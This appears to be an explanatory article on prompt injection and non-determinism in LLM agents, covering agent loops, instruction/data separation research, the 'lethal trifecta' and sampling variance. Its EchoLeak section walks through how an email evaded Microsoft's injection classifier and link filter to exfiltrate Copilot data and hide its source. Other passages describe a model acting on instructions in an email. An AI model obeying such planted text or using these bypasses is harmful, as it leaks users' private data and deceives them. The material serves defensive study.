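# Prompt injection and non-determinism in applications orchestrated by language models

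## The parts of an application run by a language model

Prompt injection and non-determinism are two sources of unreliable behaviour in software that lets a large language model (LLM) choose its actions. An LLM is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. A chatbot shows that text to a person, but many newer applications use it to decide what to do, such as which email to open, which file to change, or whom to write to. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, such as a sentence hidden in an email the model will read. Non-determinism means that the same model can produce different outputs, or take different actions, on the same input. It can spoil a routine task even without an attacker.

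The model cannot open an email or change a file by itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a survey of 22 such systems, starts from the fact that an LLM can only produce text. The system around the model holds the functions, network addresses and passwords. When an assistant sends a message, the model writes a request and ordinary code carries it out.

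### One cycle of the loop

A tool is a function that the software offers to the model, for example one that lists the day's appointments. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool, written as structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when and how to call them. The model receives only the tool's description and the results of its calls, not the tool's code.

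At the start of each cycle, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The context starts with a system message, the list of tools and the developer's instructions, followed by a note on which folders the assistant may write to and when it must ask permission. The user's standing instructions, the current working folder and the user's request come next, in that order. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

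The software sends all of this to the model, which replies with either a final message for the user or one or more tool calls. If the reply contains tool calls, the software runs them, adds the calls and their results to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. An agent is an application in which a model chooses actions in such a loop until a task is done. The orchestration layer is the model together with the ordinary software that assembles its input, runs the calls it proposes and returns the results to it.

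Codex avoids editing earlier text so that each new context begins with an exact copy of the last one and OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation. Anything a tool returns, including an attacker's email, therefore stays in the context until the history grows too long and the software replaces it with a shorter version. That version may or may not preserve the harmful part.

### Who decides, the model or the code

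Suppose a programmer wanted to email a colleague the day's appointments every morning without using an LLM. The programmer would write a script that reads the calendar, formats the entries and sends them. Every branch would be written in advance, including what happens on an empty day. If an appointment were titled "forward all mail to this address", the script would print those words in the email every time, without acting on them.

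An agent's code doesn't contain those branches. Its loop amounts to "while the model returns tool calls, run them", with no instructions for handling an empty calendar. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, an intermediate form in which a model performs individual steps but the code sets their order. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable, and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance.

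Weber draws a similar line by counting how often an application calls its model for one task. A chat makes one call, and a workflow makes as many as its process prescribes. What vendors usually call a "copilot" makes two, one to recognise what the user wants and one to carry it out. A coding agent has no set number, since the model determines when the work is finished. Copilot users see the result of each action and can keep or correct it, whereas users of coding agents see only the final result. Weber classified the systems alone and relied largely on vendors' own descriptions, so the scheme may be tidier than the products, but the shift towards less frequent human review seems clear. The definition of an agentic system in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) requires that humans check in much less often than the system acts.

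Engineers often call the ordinary software around the model a harness or scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of a model M and a harness H. The model proposes next steps. The harness determines what input the model receives, which actions it can take, what information is kept between steps and how errors are caught. A change to either can alter the agent's behaviour. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that a harness update can change the available tools, the handling of context or the stopping condition while the model stays the same. An assistant may therefore behave differently from one week to the next because its harness has changed, which is separate from non-determinism.

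The division matters for security because the same rule has a different effect in each part. If the developer writes "never send mail outside the company" in the model's instructions, the model weighs that text against all the other text in its context. If the developer writes the rule as a condition in the code of the send function, an address passes or fails whatever the model has read. The coded rule would also block a legitimate email to a customer, and most restrictions of this kind have a similar drawback. Even so, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to concentrate on safeguards outside the LLM that constrain what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from it.

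The code may also come from several authors. In Codex, the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach) covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Bolin notes that tools a user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

### An assistant with mail and calendar

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. When the user tells it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it needs only two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John Doe's address.

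Anthropic's *Gmail* and Anthropic's *Google Calendar*, catalogue pages for two connectors that link Claude to those services, list tools including `list_events`, `search_threads`, `get_message` and `send_message`. With such tools, the task might run as follows. The software sends the model the developer's instructions, the tool list and the user's request. The model replies with a call to `list_events` for today's date, and the software fetches the appointments and adds them to the context. The model then replies with a call to `send_message` with an address and a body, the software sends the email, and the model reports that it was sent. If the request had not made the address clear, the model might first have searched old emails for it, and those emails would also have entered the context.

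Not everyone who writes into that context is on the user's side.

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The application's developer |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the outside supplier of a connector |
| The request | The user, who may paste in text from elsewhere |
| Calendar entries | The user, colleagues with access, and people who send invitations |
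| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Earlier tool calls and replies | The model, after reading any of the above |

Calendar entries and emails are untrusted data, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the user may have written. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes a setting that automatically adds every invitation sent to the user's address to the calendar, so a stranger's words can appear among the day's appointments before the user has looked at them. A stricter setting automatically adds only invitations from known senders, who include contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before. The strictest adds an invitation only after the user responds to it. Once the model has read a hostile email, that email may also influence the text the model itself writes later (the last row of the table).

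The assistant can also act on the user's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send, reply to and forward emails, create and delete events, and answer invitations. By default it asks for approval before it sends anything, though in an automatic mode it can act without asking unless a check flags the action as risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list what an attacker might want from an assistant like this, and ordinary tools are enough to do everything on the list. An attacker could have the assistant forward a message to leak confidential plans, email a coworker in the user's name to request approval for something the coworker should refuse, or mark a thread as spam to hide an urgent warning. None of these tools is dangerous by design, and an assistant without them would be of little use.

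### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the user supplies it and indirect if it arrives in untrusted data. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. In the early cases, users typed the hostile text themselves, for instance to make a chatbot reveal its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the application directly. They named emails to personal assistants as one route and described an assistant that reads instructions in an email, gathers personal data and emails it out.

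Indirect injection is nearly the whole problem for the mail-and-calendar assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that the assistant has the same access as its user, who therefore gains nothing by attacking it. A shop's customer-service bot is different, because its user may well want something the shop would refuse. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is awkward when a user copies text from a web page into the request without noticing the instructions in it. This is direct injection by the definition, even though an outsider wrote the instructions.

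Prompt injection works because a model processes instructions and data as one stretch of text. David C compares the result to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the classical version, but David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable", so that developers can lower the risk and limit the damage but should not expect a complete fix.

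### Variation, traces and flows

Non-determinism means that the same task can produce different results each time it runs, because software usually picks each piece of a model's output partly by chance. According to Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent might pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the company's testers run each task several times. In the schedule example, one run might send a plain list of appointments, another might leave out the private ones, and a third might search the mailbox first.

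To compare runs, testers need a trace, the record of one run with every tool call in order, its arguments and its results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. An agent can also do more than it reports, which is more worrying for security. For example, an assistant can truthfully report that it sent the schedule but omit that it also forwarded three other messages. The trace would show the forwarded messages, but a user who reads only the final reply would not know about them.

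Traces can differ in control flow and in data flow. Control flow is which actions run and in what order, here `list_events` and then `send_message`. Data flow is which values go into those actions, here the appointments into the body of the email and John Doe's address into the recipient field. An attacker may target either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if the software commits to the two calls before the model reads the calendar, an appointment containing an injected instruction can no longer add a third call, but it can still change what the boss reads. Their request to "notify my regular collaborators" about a vacation is harder to protect because the list of recipients comes from the mailbox. Ordinary variation can also affect either flow. An unplanned mailbox search changes the control flow, and a missing appointment changes the data flow.

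### Where the two risks meet

*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence against indirect injection, reduces the loop to two lines:

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

Aₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ)

Hₜ, the context at step t, contains the user's task T, all earlier actions A and all earlier observations O, which are the results that tools returned. The model, π, gives every possible next action a probability given that context. The sign ~ means that the next action, Aₜ, is drawn according to those probabilities.

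Both risks are visible in the second line. A person who gets a sentence into a calendar entry has written part of O and so changed the probabilities that π assigns. The model then draws from those probabilities, which makes its behavior non-deterministic. Whether an attack leads to a harmful action is therefore a matter of probability, and one run in which the assistant ignored a hostile appointment is weak evidence that it will ignore the same appointment tomorrow. Each draw and its result also become part of the next context, so an early difference can alter everything after it.

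Prompt injection differs from random failure because an attacker has a goal. A developer who runs the schedule task a thousand times and counts the failures has a fair estimate of how often it will fail by chance next month, provided the model, the software and the kind of request stay the same. But an attacker can reword an invitation until one version works. The developer learns very little about that version from a thousand harmless runs, because nobody had written it yet.

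## How injected text takes control of an application's actions

An attacker who keeps rewording an invitation is trying to find a version that the model will treat as an instruction. Such versions exist because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. The software splits the whole context into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" therefore has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email.

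Markers in the context show where each part begins and what role it has. But these markers are tokens too, and the model has learned how to interpret them only through training. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to resist injection, assumes that well-written software keeps genuine markers out of untrusted text, so that an email cannot close its own section and open a new one. An attacker can still write text that resembles a marker, and the model may mistake it for a real one.

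Inside the model the parts mix further. The model updates its representation of each token through attention, a weighted sum over the text so far. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum at a position c that influences a decision, such as whether to call a tool:

h_c = Σ α_cj v_j (trusted tokens j) + Σ α_cj v_j (untrusted tokens j)

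Here v_j is the information that token j contributes, and α_cj is the weight it receives. If any weight in the second sum is nonzero, the email influences the decision. A model that gave the email no weight anywhere couldn't summarise it.

A model might still work out where each token came from and discount the untrusted ones. Pant and colleagues show that, for equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would mislabel one case in twenty. They also say that training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee the same behaviour for every possible encoding of a message, and conclude that no mechanism inside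 such a model can guarantee that it will resist every prompt injection.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The overlap is certain for raw embeddings, because both kinds of text use the same words, but Pant and colleagues have to assume it for representations deeper in the network. Even without a guarantee, a model may fail only very rarely. The theorem also does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block attention between them, or have software outside the model control tool permissions.

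### The comparison with SQL injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection". In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, followed instructions in the sentence instead of translating it. A day later, Willison (2022) compared this to SQL injection, an attack on databases, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

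Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's username between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can end the username early and make the database run the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the username, and the database fixes the query's structure before filling the placeholder, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a username.

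Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model had both inputs, but injection through the data input still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered such "parameterized prompts" extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing models.

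Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell a command from a value, but natural language has no grammar that does this. "Please confirm by Friday" is an instruction to the assistant if the user types it, to the user if a colleague emails it, and to neither of them if it appears in an old thread. Models handle this badly by default. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, it paraphrased them correctly only 19.8% of the time.

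Users also often want the assistant to act on what it reads, a difficulty that databases don't have. In one test task that Chen and colleagues use as an example, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The agent has to take the new amount from the notice, so an attacker who can edit the notice can change the payment by entering a false amount, without adding any instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks context-dependent and finds that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress the content that these tasks require.

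David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect a similar fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had begun to depend on databases without protecting them, and better defaults later made it rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, and he doubts that a similar fix will arrive.

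### How well models keep instructions and data apart

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure the missing boundary. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, instructions s and data d. They add a stray request x, the probe, to one input or the other and compare the results:

separation = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

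D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that only joins its inputs together scores zero, because moving the probe doesn't change its output distribution.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the researchers estimate it using probes with one-word answers that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are among its instructions. A model that answers 80 probes among its instructions, and 60 of those in the data, scores 25%.

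Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on SEP, their dataset of 9,160 examples. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to do worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, in which case a high score may reflect a lack of ability.

The problem came partly from the set-up, because the models had no separate input for data. The researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. With a prompt that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4 scored 95.3%. But GPT-4 had also helped to create the dataset, and it still answered hundreds of the probes. The average score of the seven models with public weights rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised their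 average to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

These results date from 2024, and results for newer models vary widely by test. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues tried the SEP probes on two commercial models from 2025. They put the injected text in a tool result, the type of input that developers had trained the models to trust least. The attacks succeeded on 52.6% of examples with GPT-5 and 74.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 scores because an example counted as a success if any of six versions of the attack worked. On AgentDojo, a test in which injected text tries to trigger a harmful tool call, the rates were only 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

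One explanation is that developers have mostly taught these models to avoid suspicious actions, and much less to ignore instructions that appear in data. An injected question about crows is harmless, so a model may well answer it to be helpful. The AgentDojo figures also make models look somewhat more resistant than they are, because the attacks used one fixed style and the software repeated the user's request after the tool results. The SEP figures may make models look less resistant than they are. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that scoring by matching words can count an attack as successful when the model only quotes the injected instruction without following it.

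A change to the model's design can also help. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens their own embeddings by splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by 90 degrees, so "send" in an email no longer has the same representation as it does in a request. After ordinary training that included no attacks, SEP scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models without the rotation. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect attacks, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Data tokens were distinguishable from the first layer, yet the models still followed some of the instructions in them, so marking text as data is not enough to stop a model from following instructions in it. The method also depends on the software to label data correctly, which is easy for an email but harder for text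 that a user has pasted into a request.

### Ways into the context

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page that a user had open. Text on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see it. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a later demonstration of the same trick against Google's programming tool Antigravity, in which the instructions were on a web page in type one pixel high.

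An attacker can email injected text directly to a target, while text on a web page reaches only those who visit the page. Greshake and colleagues also describe multi-stage injections, in which a short, inconspicuous text makes the model retrieve a longer one from elsewhere. A filter that inspects only the email would miss the longer text.

Many company assistants search a store of documents and add the best-matching passages to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To inject text this way, an attacker must get a passage into the store and make it match a question that somebody will ask. Wang and colleagues class such stores as partially trusted, but note that most research treats them as trusted. That assumption seems too trusting if the store includes uploads or mail from outsiders.

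Fewer people write tool descriptions than emails, but the descriptions enter the context before any email does, even if the model never calls the tool. A supplier who put instructions into the description of a harmless weather tool could therefore influence how the model uses the mail tool. A user who sees only the tool's name in a menu would be unlikely to notice.

An injection lasts longer if the model copies the hostile text into memory that it keeps between sessions. The text then returns in later conversations, even after the user has deleted the email it came from. Syed and colleagues warn that compromised information can carry over between sessions in this way.

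Messages from other agents can also carry injected text. Narisetty and colleagues count these messages, along with stored memory, as untrusted, because an agent that has read a hostile page may repeat the page's instructions in a report to the next agent. A digital signature on the report would prove which agent sent it, but not that the contents were harmless. Greshake and colleagues foresaw worms that spread through email assistants, where each infected assistant sends the injection to other users.

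### From planted text to a tool call

An instruction can take effect even when it is not hostile. In their study of whether models separate instructions from data, Zverev and colleagues gave Phi-3-medium the role of an email client and told it to summarise some emails and never act on requests in them. One email, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The model responded with a call to send the confirmation.

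A deliberate attack on the mail-and-calendar assistant could take the same route. The attacker sends an email. A few days later, the user asks for a summary of the week's messages, and the software adds the email to the context as an ordinary search result. The model may then write a call to `send_message` with the attacker's address and text from a confidential thread. The tool name and arguments are valid, so the software sends the message with the user's credentials. The model then writes the summary.

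The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the code. According to Greshake and colleagues, the attacker may not need to spell out the steps, because a model given only a goal can often work them out. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the assistant also completes the user's task. David C advises developers to judge the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

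The attack can still fail at several points. The search may not return the email, the model may ignore it, the assistant may lack a suitable tool, or the software may ask the user before it sends anything.

### The "lethal trifecta"

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for data theft: the system has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The mail-and-calendar assistant meets all three once the user connects a mailbox.

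The rule is useful because removing any one condition prevents the theft. An agent that reads the open web but no private files has nothing secret to leak. An assistant that works only on documents the user wrote doesn't receive an attacker's instructions, but few people would want a mail assistant with that restriction because it couldn't read incoming mail. Blocking outside communication is harder than it looks, because an agent without a send function may still have other ways to send data out.

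Theft is only one kind of harm, however, and most of the others don't need all three conditions.

| Harm | Access to private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential plan reaches the attacker | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The assistant deletes appointments | Only the power to change them | Needed | Not needed |
| A summary of a document is biased or false | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
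| A CV with hidden text passes automatic screening | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A colleague gets a false request in the user's name | Not needed | Needed | Internal mail is enough |
| The assistant becomes unusable | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Untrusted content is the only condition that every row shares. David C describes the CV case, in which a recruitment system reads hidden text in a job application and approves the candidate. The attacker gains an interview but receives no data.

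Research on attacks also covers much more than data theft. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 had goals that compromised integrity, such as hijacking an action or changing a score. Four aimed at confidential data, and two at making a system unavailable. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what criminals do. The categories also overlap, since an attacker may hijack an action to steal data. Still, a developer who checks only for Willison's three conditions would miss much of what these papers cover.

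David C passes on a broader rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot delete the user's appointments, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule would prevent the deletion and the false request as well as the theft, but not a biased summary, which a model can write without tools. Greshake and colleagues warn that users may believe such a summary because of its confident tone, particularly when the original is long or in another language.

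### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers questions using the employee's mail, files and chat history. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported a way to extract data from it with a single email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

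Although only employees could use Copilot, anyone could send them email. The researchers' email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. They worded the instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through. Business email often contains similar wording, so a stricter classifier would probably have blocked some legitimate messages.

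Copilot then had to retrieve the email. An email about one topic would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that repeated the instructions under headings on many everyday workplace subjects. Copilot retrieved it when they asked about various topics. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, although they still had to ask Copilot something that brought the email into the context.

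The instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Microsoft had a safeguard against this as well, a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common notation with the same effect. The researchers used that notation for an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images automatically and would send the stolen data to the server as part of the address, without a click.

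The browser had its own list of sites it could load images from, and the attacker's server was not on it. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through Teams. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint and worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, which the Teams version didn't require. The email also told the model not to mention it as a source, so the answer gave the user no hint of where the instructions had come from.

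According to Ravia, anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history, documents and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The model could leak only what the software had put in its context, so the whole mailbox was not exposed at once.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Ravia does not explain which steps Microsoft closed. Blocking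 either the unusual link notation or the detour through Teams would have broken this chain, but would not have made the model better at telling an email from an instruction.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind, and *EchoLeak*, a scholarly case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes it as the first zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, seeing an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products and another case of the lethal trifecta. Both views seem fair, since hiding data in a web address was an old method, but earlier attacks had usually needed more help from the victim. Aim Security also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress what was new.

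EchoLeak also shows how easily a developer can overlook the third condition of the trifecta. The data was sent out in the address of an image when the browser displayed the answer, so Copilot did not need to call a tool that sends mail. A rule that checked only the recipients of outgoing messages would not have caught the leak.

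## Why repeated runs differ, and how differences spread

An attack such as EchoLeak depends on how a model responds to a fixed piece of text, and that response can change from one run to the next, as can the response to a harmless request. The differences start inside a single model call, before any tool has run.

### Sampling and temperature

At each position in its output, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

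pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how much more likely tokens with higher logits are to be chosen. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the mail assistant is about to write a greeting and has only two candidates, "Dear" with a score of 2 and "Hi" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Dear" has a probability of 73%. At 2 its probability falls to 62%, and at 0.5 it rises to 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Dear" approaches 100%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding, and it should always produce the same text from the same context.

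Developers of agents often can't choose the temperature any more. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a developer sets, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change in Sonnet 5. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message that developers get for any temperature other than the default of 1. Braintrust, a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, advises developers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning is switched off. If the software ignores the setting without returning an error, a developer may wrongly believe that the agent runs at temperature zero.

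### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even where temperature zero is available, the output can vary because of rounding. Computers store a model's values with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of the additions. Working from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with the second and third 4, so the result is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8. Their sum is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Both orders are legitimate, and the exact answer is 1012.

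Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* why a server switches between such orders. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, to use its graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently. A single request would leave part of the chip idle, so the software splits each sum in two and adds the halves in parallel, as in the second calculation. Four requests are enough to occupy the whole chip, so the software adds each row of numbers from start to finish, as in the first. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore affects the last digits of the model's scores.

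Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the changing order to the way a GPU schedules its parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time, although the threads ran in parallel. According to the article, a server is deterministic given the requests from all its users, but each user sees only their own request, so the result looks random. This second explanation seems better supported for ordinary servers, and it also fits the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, since batch size was one of the things they varied.

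A change in the last digit of a token's score usually has no effect, because the highest-scoring token stays the highest. It matters when two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The chosen word becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

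In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the texts then separate. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal load, where the server grouped them into changing batches. In most cases, the two outputs initially agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs agreed for close to zero tokens before differing again.

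### The Feynman test and the price of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. They first differed in how they described his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight, both of which are correct.

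The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later measurements showed a larger slowdown. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes short stretches of it in batches of a fixed size. If the two versions differ, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there.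 More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check.

CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each new prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. It handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant software in the same time. Its guarantee of repeatable output holds only while the hardware, software version and number format stay the same, so it would no longer hold after a move to a newer type of GPU.

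Yuan and colleagues tested how hardware and batch size affect results by running four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. For one of these, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three answers. Its output length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Accuracy for the two models without such reasoning varied by less than 2 points, partly because a shorter text has fewer places where two tokens might tie.

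The number format explains most of this. These results came from BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits of precision. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps 23 digits. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

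A language model's output does not have to vary between runs at temperature zero. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found greedy decoding exactly reproducible on the researchers' own local installation. A company that sends its requests to a shared commercial service does not control the system that runs the model.

### When the provider changes the model

The model behind a product may change over weeks or months. A user may not be able to tell such a change from non-determinism, although it isn't non-determinism in the strict sense, because the outputs come from different models.

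OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product in which a router sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals such as users' preferences, and once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled the remaining questions. The same question could therefore go to different models on the same day.

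Developers who build their own agents can avoid some of this by requesting a dated version of a model, but only until that version is retired. OpenAI's model list gives 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for a small GPT-5.4 model released in March 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that applications may need updates because the company regularly retires older models. Results from repeated tests of an agent therefore stop applying when its model is retired, if not sooner.

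### From a different word to a different run

When a chatbot writes "New York City" instead of "Queens", it still answers the question. In an agent, a small difference in wording like this can change the tool call. The tool then returns different data, and the next call starts from a different context.

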